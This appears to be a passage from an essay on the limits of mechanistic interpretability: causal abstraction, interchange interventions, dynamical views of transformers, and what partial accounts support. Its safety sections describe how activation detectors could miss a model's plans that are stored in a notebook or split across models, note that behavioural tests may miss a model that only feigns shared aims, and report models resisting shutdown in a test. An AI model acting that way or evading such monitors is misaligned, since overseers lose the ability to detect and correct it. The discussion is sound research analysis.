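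A step of 1 can be too long for the smooth description to be accurate. If f(h) = −2.5h, the smooth process shrinks h to 8 percent of its value in one unit of time. Layers with the same f overshoot zero by more each time, like the step-by-step governor with c = 2.5, so h grows in size. The network takes the steps, so when the two descriptions disagree, the smooth equation is wrong about the network.

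Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) took the smooth view and modelled tokens as particles that influence one another through attention. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as tokens converging towards clusters of related meaning as depth increases. A toy version shows how this can happen. Three tokens start at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and every layer moves each token halfway to the average position of all tokens within a distance of 2, including itself. Each layer halves the gap between the first two tokens, so after ten layers it is about 0.001, while the third token never moves. This is a thick account because we can derive the number of clusters from the rule.

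The derivation works because every layer follows the same rule. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the update is h_next = h + f_ℓ(h), where ℓ is the layer number. Layer 12 could separate the tokens that layer 11 brought together. A state that one layer leaves unchanged may not be a fixed point for the next, and the process ends at the last layer whether or not the state has settled. We can still give a thick account, but it has to include a rule for every layer.

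The analogy is closer for looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four of them. In three, the activations settled into a cycle. A fixed point can produce such a cycle. Suppose the block has two layers, A and then B, and a full loop leaves x unchanged, so B(A(x)) = x. If A turns x into y, then B turns y back into x. The activations alternate between x and y, and each layer has the same input and output on every loop.

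The fourth model, Ouro, never settled. Over the first eight loops, each of its layers had much the same attention patterns from one loop to the next, as in the other models, but the patterns drifted in later loops. We therefore could not predict what happens when the models run for longer from a description of the stages in the first eight loops.

Blayney and colleagues traced part of the difference to whether a model feeds the original input back in at every loop. In randomly initialised test models, leaving this out always made the activations unstable. In the simplest linear version, a loop without the input carries the old state forward in full (λ = 1 in every direction), so nothing pulls the state back. Feeding the input back in usually made the models stable, but not when they used Ouro's method of rescaling activations.

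If a looped model is only approaching a fixed point, the route it takes may not matter. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that keep refining their activations until they are close to a fixed point, however many steps that takes. But some looped models keep circling instead. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that such an orbit might help with the computation or might just be a disturbance that dies away slowly. Researchers can't tell which from a plot of the orbit, but they could damp the orbit and see whether the answers get worse.

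### When a path predicts the answer

Damirchi and colleagues tested whether the path of activations through an ordinary transformer can be used to tell if a statement is correct. They gave a model a question with one candidate answer and recorded the change in activations at every layer and token. Simple measures such as the path's speed and curvature did not consistently predict correctness. They then trained a small recurrent network to classify the whole path.

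For Llama 3.1 8B, a path classifier trained on one set of difficult science questions averaged 79.3 percent on eight other question sets. A linear probe, which uses a single direction in the activations of a middle layer, averaged 70.5 percent. A version of the classifier that ignored the order of the changes got 73.2 percent, so the order seems to carry information.

Some of the results should make us cautious. The classifier trained on science questions scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1 percent. Damirchi and colleagues argue that changes in activations reveal more about the process than the activations do, but a classifier trained on the activations themselves did better in the same test, averaging 83.6 percent on the other eight sets. It did worse with a different training set.

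Even if the predictions are reliable, they don't explain how the model reaches its answer. The classifier takes the path as input after the model has produced it. It doesn't describe how one layer's activations lead to the next, and Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features it uses "remain implicit". They suggest using the classifier to choose components to intervene on. If changing a component altered both the path and the model's answer as researchers had predicted, that would be evidence about the mechanism.

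### Feedback through the text

When a language model writes a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. This is a feedback loop, like those in the governor and the fly's clock. We can't see how it behaves over time by examining one pass.

Suppose a model has written the same phrase n times in a row, and consider two rules for the probability that it writes the phrase again:

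- Rule A: n/(n + 1), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.
- Rule B: 1 − 1/(n + 1)², which gives 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on.

Under both rules, each repetition makes another more likely. Starting from one copy, the probability of N more in a row is 1/(N + 1) under rule A and (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)) under rule B. For 99 more copies, that is 1 percent under A and 50.5 percent under B. A model that follows rule A always stops repeating itself eventually, whereas one that follows rule B has a 50 percent chance of continuing forever. A circuit account of one forward pass might explain the probability of another repetition after a given number of copies, but we need the whole rule to know whether the model can repeat itself forever.

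We also need to know how the program selects tokens, because the network's weights alone don't determine the output. If the program always takes the more likely option, both models repeat the phrase forever once they have written it twice, because the probability of another copy is then above one half.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded activations while GPT-2-medium, an older model with 24 layers, generated 256 tokens at a time. They compared five conditions, with 15 runs of each:

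- prompts that asked for proofs, plans or explanations
- prompts that asked the model to repeat a word or phrase
- the reasoning prompts with very random token selection
- the reasoning prompts with most attention heads removed from the last four layers
- the reasoning prompts with noise added to the weights of those layers

They averaged two measures from neuroscience into an index. The first is how long fluctuations in the activations persist, with values typical of a waking brain scoring highest. The second is how much the synchrony between activations varies. Ordinary reasoning had the highest index, at 0.41. The two damaged models scored 0.17 and 0.19, random selection scored −0.19, and repetition scored −0.58.

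The evidence for these differences is weak. When Ugail and Howard compared reasoning with each of the other conditions and corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference from random selection was significant. They also report a t statistic of 2.48 for reasoning against repetition, but their averages and standard errors imply about 7.9. The conditions produced different kinds of text, so the index may mostly reflect the text. For example, a model that writes "hello" 256 times will have repetitive activations whatever its mechanism.

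We could still learn something about feedback from the damaged models. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Within a forward pass, later layers can't affect earlier ones, so any real effect on the recorded layers must have travelled through the text. The damage would have changed which tokens the program selected, and those tokens would have changed the activations in later passes. Researchers couldn't detect this effect by studying a single pass.

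### Whether the field studies only snapshots

Ugail and Howard say that interpretability methods "predominantly analyse static snapshots or local causal relationships" and neglect change over time. This is largely fair as a criticism of how the field studies long answers. An attribution graph, for example, covers one prompt and one next token. But the earlier circuits they cite, for names and for modular addition, perform tasks with single-token answers. Those tasks involve no feedback loop, and the accounts of the circuits do trace the computation from layer to layer.

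Researchers have also studied change over time more than the charge suggests. They have looked for fixed points in recurrent networks for over a decade, and Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, lists several earlier studies of how activations move while a language model reasons. In one, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) modelled the movement from sentence to sentence as a steady drift with random disturbances and switches between several regimes, which is at least an attempt at a transition rule. Ugail and Howard also study change over time, but their description of it is thin, because their index summarizes a recording and we can't derive the next state from it.

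Anderson's own study tests whether we can predict the end of a chain of reasoning without following the steps. It is a single-author preprint from a company, so it deserves only modest weight. In a pilot test on legal tasks, a small network predicted the final activations from the beginning of the chain, and those predictions gave the right answer 63.6 percent of the time, 10 percentage points above the baselines. But even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the model could have skipped the steps.

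Anderson also reports that successive movements of the activations tend to point in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4, and interprets this as an oscillation common to all reasoning. But the average cosine would be about −0.5 if the activations at each token were random and unrelated to those at the previous token, because each movement starts where the previous one ended. A value of −0.4 may therefore show little more than that neighbouring tokens have quite different activations.

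### Transformations built from the prompt

Attention complicates the picture of a network that applies fixed weights to changing activations. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, argue that a transformer uses the prompt to build some of the transformations it then applies. For each token, an attention head computes a key k and a value v. It compares the current position's query q with every key, turns the results into proportions a₁, a₂ and so on, and outputs

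a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

We can think of an attention head as a small network with one hidden unit for each token. The keys are its incoming weights and the values are its outgoing weights, and all of them depend on the prompt. If each key and each value has 64 numbers, a 1,000-token prompt creates 128,000 such weights in one head, and a 2,000-token prompt creates twice as many. The trained weights stay the same. Each token the model generates adds another key and value, so the model's own output helps determine the transformations it applies later.

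Giunti and Garavaglia show that their description is equivalent to the usual one, so both predict the same outputs. We can treat the keys and values either as activations or as temporary weights. Treating them as temporary weights makes it clearer that an attribution graph leaves out part of what the prompt builds when it freezes the attention patterns. In a shorter paper, *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), they acknowledge that earlier networks also used weights that depend on the input.

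They connect this to GPT-4.5's results in a Turing test. Judges took the model for a human in 72.8 percent of conversations when it had a 187-word prompt describing a personality, and in 35.5 percent when it had a 21-word prompt. This shows that the prompt matters, but it only weakly supports their account, because any model that responds to instructions could show the same difference.

In a very small transformer, we can write out the rule and see what attention can't do. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied models with one layer and one attention head that predict the next value of a changing quantity. A regular oscillation with frequency ω obeys

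x_next = 2 cos(ω) x_now − x_before

For a slow oscillation, the first coefficient is positive and the second is negative. But the proportions in attention are never negative. The simplest version of the model has only attention and reads one number at a time, so its coefficients for past values all have the same sign, and its predictions are too smooth. Duthé and colleagues found that when an MLP follows the attention layer, attention can instead reconstruct missing state variables from past values. For example, two recent positions of a pendulum indicate its velocity.

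### How training produces the network

Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks* compares our understanding of trained networks to knowing roughly how evolution works without understanding the biology of a particular organism. As with children's memory, explaining how a trained network works doesn't explain how it came to work that way.

A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training rewards it for returning the input unchanged, so the product p = ab should become 1. If the weights start out equal and each adjustment is small, the product follows

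dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

in suitable units of time. If p starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Someone who watched the network's performance would see a long period with almost no progress and then a rapid improvement, although the training rule never changed. The finished weights don't record how long the wait was. If the weights start out unequal, training can end with 2 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, and the network does exactly the same thing.

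Larger networks also learn some abilities suddenly. Anderson cites a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads emerge during an abrupt transition in training. Other networks first memorise their training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that their addition network developed its circular method gradually before its accuracy on new sums jumped. Measuring only accuracy would have suggested that the method appeared all at once.

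Comparing a network before and after training can also show which properties training didn't produce. In Hannagan's image network, fixed points attract the state even when the recurrent part has random weights, so attraction comes from the network's design. Someone who studied only the trained network might have credited training with the attraction. Training did reduce the typical size of the largest λ at a fixed point from 0.24 to 0.15, and the ratio of the most that one step can stretch a disturbance to this λ rose from about 7 to about 23. In the sentiment networks, the states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions than those of trained ones, so the design alone does not produce the concentration along a line.

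These comparisons cover only two points in time, so they can't show when a change happened or whether it was gradual. To find out, researchers would have to save the weights at many points during training and repeat the analysis on each set. A thick account would also need a rule that predicts how the fixed points move as the weights change.

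## What a thin account of a network supports

Most accounts of large language models are thin, or give a rule that holds only near one prompt. People want to use these accounts to predict what a model will do with new inputs, to change its behavior, and to show that it is safe. Each use requires information that a list of stages leaves out.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Suppose a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, as in the Dallas example. We ask it for the capital of the state containing Portland, but there is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine. From the list of stages, we can predict that the model will answer "Salem" if its activations represent Oregon and "Augusta" if they represent Maine. We can't predict which state they will represent, or what the model will do if they represent both. To predict that, we need to know how strongly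 "Portland" activates the features for each state and how the next step combines them.

We also need evidence that the model goes through these steps on prompts nobody has studied. One way to look for it is causal abstraction, which tests whether an algorithm and a network respond the same way when someone intervenes on both.

The test addresses an old philosophical question about what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount an early answer, which required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states that preserved the order of the steps. Critics replied that this was too easy to satisfy, because anyone free to choose the mapping can find one for almost any system. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the mapping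 to hold under interventions too.

Let i be an intervention on the network, such as overwriting some of its activations, and let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm. Let τ translate the network's state into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i)

for every intervention the mapping covers. This extends the earlier condition for a coarse rule to interventions. An algorithm that meets it is more than a list of stages, because it specifies how to compute each variable from the ones before.

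We can see how this works in a small example adapted from Geiger and colleagues. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One variable, B₁, records whether the first two inputs are equal, and another, B₂, records whether the last two are. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network computes

d₁ = |x₁ − x₂|,  d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

with one pair of neurons for d₁ and another for d₂. An output of 0 means "yes" and 0.01 means "no".

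Given 0, 0, 0, 1, both the algorithm and the network output "no", because the first pair is equal and the last pair isn't. Now we overwrite the neurons for d₁ with the values they would have if the input began 1, 0. The matching change in the algorithm makes B₁ false. Since B₂ is also false, the answer becomes "yes". In the network, d₁ becomes 1 and the output falls from 0.01 to 0, which also means "yes". Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by the share of swaps for which it correctly predicts the network's answer.

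Someone designed this network to match the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reports that if we instead train a network on the same task, looking at its weights doesn't reveal whether it implements the algorithm. Researchers therefore search by computer for the variables. The search adjusts a reversible mapping from the activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for B₁ and some for B₂, until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts.

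### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given some fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that would produce it. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are.

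The assumptions make the result less surprising. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from them and compute the values the algorithm's variables would take. After a swap, it can compute the answer the algorithm would give and set the activations so that the network produces that answer. The translation is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so we learn nothing from the match about how the network computes its answers.

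Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their task was to complete sentences about two people with the right name, and their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on every swap, although those models couldn't do the task. One model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was nearly perfect from the start.

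Restricting the translation makes the test informative again. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which in effect rotate the activations so that each variable corresponds to a few directions. With this restriction, the match for the 410-million-weight model was nearly perfect only after full training. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. Without that assumption, we have to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

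Another restriction is to require the translation to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the translation and a different set to test it, the flexible translation did badly. This restriction seems better for predicting behaviour, because it tests the account on the kind of input for which predictions are wanted. It also requires no assumption about how the network stores information. Geiger and colleagues likewise think researchers should study these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction.

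### Many explanations of one small network

Several incompatible accounts may pass even strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

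They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only input A is 1 and whether only input B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in a combined 159 different ways.

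A single neuron can fit more than one label. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes AND if we count only 2 as "on", and OR if we count both 1 and 2. Both labels are consistent with its values, and we don't have to choose between them if we describe the neuron as a sum. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from replacing a neuron's rule with a coarse label. This doesn't explain why there are 85 circuits, although some of them may differ only in parts that don't affect the answer.

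When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and language models might have fewer rival interpretations because the same weights have to perform many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

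Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network agree about every input and intervention we care about, we don't have to choose between them. But researchers usually know only that the accounts agree on the cases they have tested. If the accounts disagree about some other case, we need to know which is right there, and choosing the simpler one may not help, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

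### Changing behaviour

We can often change what a model does without knowing much about how it works. To change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", researchers needed to know which features to swap, but not the whole rule the model used to produce the answer.

A list of stages is less helpful for predicting side effects. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described an experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. But later work showed that if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, such a model may also answer "Rome". According to Nanda, the edit had left the association with Paris in place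 and added a much stronger one with Rome, which also affected answers to other questions. The stages are the same whether the edit replaced the old fact or added a stronger one: the model reads the name, looks up a city and gives an answer. To predict the mistake about Obama, we would have to know how strong the new signal is and what else it affects.

An intervention can also work by using a feature that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen even with linear translations. Suppose one number in a model records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1), and nothing later in the model uses it. Another number makes the next verb plural if it is above zero. This second number is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", so the verb is singular.

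Suppose a researcher treats the sum of the two numbers as a single feature. The sum is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". To give the first sentence the second sentence's value, the researcher has to raise the sum by 2, which the translation does by raising each number by 1. The number that controls the verb becomes 0.5, so "the man" now takes a plural verb. Only the researcher's feature connects gender to the verb, but the model appears to make verbs agree with gender.

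They found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm for this has a variable for whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping in the variable's value from the second sum should change the first answer to 81. Using a slightly more flexible translation than a rotation, they found a two-dimensional part of the activations that let them make such changes. But removing this part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

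They also mapped how the answer changed as they moved the activations within the two dimensions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The model does use a feature for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and for that feature each prompt was already in the region that produced the matching verb. This map is better evidence than the successful swaps because it shows whether the model's ordinary activations match its ordinary answers. Someone who only wants to turn 91 into 81 can still use the carry feature, but we can't conclude from it that the model adds by carrying.

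### When later layers compensate

The small drop in accuracy after the removal isn't decisive either, because a model can make up for a missing part. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-weight version of the language model Chinchilla as it recalled facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the prediction with how much the prediction changed when they removed the layer. Removing some layers with a large direct contribution did little harm, because later layers changed what they did and typically restored about 70 percent of the original output.

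A before-and-after comparison therefore underestimates such a layer's contribution. If a layer contributes 10 units to the score of the right answer and later layers restore 70 percent of that when it is removed, removing it lowers the score by only 3 units. Removing a layer that contributes 3 units and has no backup would have the same effect. The comparison correctly measures the effect of removing each layer, but anyone who takes that effect as the layer's contribution in normal operation will underestimate the first layer by a factor of more than three.

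Removing a layer can also change what later layers do, and they may compensate for the loss. Researchers can measure the removed layer's direct contribution by holding all the later layers at their original values, as attribution graphs hold the attention patterns, but then they can't see the compensation. To understand both, they need to know how the later layers respond to different inputs. This is part of the transition rule, and a stage such as "layer 12 recalls the fact" doesn't include it.

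Some developers train networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its ability to compensate. Rushing and Nanda reported compensation in language models again in 2024, and Sutter and colleagues cite both studies as a reason for caution about their own removal test.

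A model can partly recover from losing a layer even if no later layer does anything new. Models rescale their activations, so when one contribution disappears, the others may count for more. Suppose one layer and the rest of the model each contribute 4 towards the right answer, and the activations also have a component of 6 at right angles to that direction. The activations' overall size is √(8² + 6²) = 10, and dividing by it gives the right answer a score of 8/10 = 0.8. Without the layer, the size falls to √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 and the score to 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.4, so rescaling alone recovers nearly two-fifths of the loss.

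### Assuring safety

To show that a model is safe, we have to rule out behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A list of stages from a few hundred prompts shows what the model did on those prompts, but not that it has no other way to produce a harmful answer, or that the same stages will lead to the same result on other prompts.

Some critics argue that mechanistic work on safety depends on two assumptions. One is that as AI systems improve, their structure will stay similar enough for today's methods to remain useful. The other is that we can reliably infer how a system will behave from what we find inside it.

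The history of the field somewhat supports the worry about structure. Researchers had to develop new methods when transformers replaced recurrent networks. Mamba, a newer design, updates a running state instead of comparing tokens directly. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that its calculations are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention, but they still had to adapt the existing tools to use them on Mamba. AI systems may also come to design their successors, perhaps in ways people find hard to interpret.

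This is a good reason not to assume that findings about one model hold for the next. It is a weaker objection to studying a particular model whose weights stay fixed in ordinary use, because developers could repeat the analysis for each new release. That would be a lot of work, however, if each analysis took months.

The worry about inference is more serious, and it applies even if the weights never change. Suppose researchers can reliably detect a model's plans in its activations, and a developer then gives the model a notebook and access to other programs. Part of the plan may be in the notebook, where the detector can't find it. The detector could also miss a plan if several models share a task and each handles only a harmless-looking part of it. In our terms, the system has new state variables, so a rule for the network alone no longer determines what the system does next.

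An account can easily omit something that matters. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the chip were essential even though they weren't connected to the path from input to output, because the circuit relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts. Engineers working from a diagram of the connections would have thought they could safely remove the unconnected parts.

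### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability seeks the wrong kind of explanation. Large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down; meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking molecules.

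They also argue that if a description short enough for a person to hold in mind could capture an advanced model's behaviour, we might not have needed such a large model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such a description might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. A description that short also leaves out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

The argument from size, like Lillicrap and Kording's point about compression, applies to whole models but not to each of their abilities, as the short formula for addition on a circle shows. The point about unusual cases is stronger, because an approximate rule may work on almost all inputs and fail on the few that matter for safety. But it also counts against representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to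 traits such as honesty. Those patterns are simplifications too, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that such a pattern could combine unrelated things.

Meteorologists ignore individual molecules, but they have equations for how pressure, temperature and wind change. Their account is thick at a higher level, so the weather example doesn't support thin accounts. Researchers could look for a similarly thick, higher-level account of a network.

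Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with the field's record, and say that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to different kinds in another dataset. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of a 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla that were involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. These examples show that thin accounts often fail on new inputs. But the list also includes saliency maps, which Olah meant to contrast with mechanistic interpretability when he named it, so not all of the list is mechanistic work.

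In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that the field is reductionist. They point out that mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, as a neuron's firing includes the opening of its ion channels, and that explanations at either level are mechanistic. Researchers who study patterns across many neurons may therefore also be studying mechanisms.

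Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, produce finer or coarser features depending on the settings researchers choose. Many researchers consider this a defect because they think the method should find the model's real features. Williams and colleagues propose judging a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model, which could mean using different divisions for different purposes.

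This is a good answer to someone who thinks only neurons or only large-scale patterns are real. It doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who looked for explanations that shared a purpose and a way of simplifying. "The network computes AND here" and "the network computes OR here" are rival accounts at the same level, so we still need a way to choose between them even if we accept that there are many levels.

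### How much of a model we need to understand

Nanda once hoped to reverse engineer models completely. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that he no longer saw a realistic path to this, and that models were so complicated and messy that examining their internals couldn't guarantee they weren't deceptive. He thought no other method could guarantee this either, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. Partial understanding could still help them test and monitor models and investigate incidents.

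Very simple methods work well for some of these purposes. A linear probe is a formula that checks whether a model's activations point in a direction associated with some property, such as the harmfulness of a request. It doesn't describe stages or a rule that connects them. But in experiments by Nanda's team, probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and they needed little enough compute to run on every request.

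Probes that detect harmful requests are useful for monitoring but don't amount to assurance. The interview's summary reports 99.9 percent accuracy for such probes. Suppose the error rate is the same for harmful and harmless requests, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, the probe would flag nearly all of the 100 harmful ones, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. A company could check those 1,100 requests more carefully. But it would learn nothing from the probe about kinds of harm that the probe wasn't built to detect.

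Researchers sometimes don't need a model's internals to explain its behaviour. When models resisted being shut down partway through a set of maths problems, one of Nanda's colleagues read their written reasoning and found that the models seemed to be trying to finish the problems. When he changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared. This is reasonable evidence about why the models resisted in that test, because he changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed too. It isn't evidence of what other models would do, or what the same models would do with a different task.

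The best argument for complete understanding is that these methods leave gaps. Even if researchers understand 90 percent of what happens in a model, the dangerous behaviour may come from the other 10 percent. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and that behavioural tests may miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. With a full account, we could in principle predict what a model would do in situations nobody had thought to test.

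This shows why a full account would be valuable, but not that anyone can produce one. Even small networks have been hard to explain correctly. Nanda said that *A Toy Model of Universality*, which studied networks far smaller than any chatbot, needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors, and that he still wasn't entirely sure about the latest one.

A full account of one part of a model may be a more realistic aim. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of one MLP for every possible sum without running the MLP on any of them. A similar bound for a component of a language model would support a claim about everything that component could do, including on untested inputs. Researchers would still have to show that no other part of the model could produce the behaviour they wanted to rule out.
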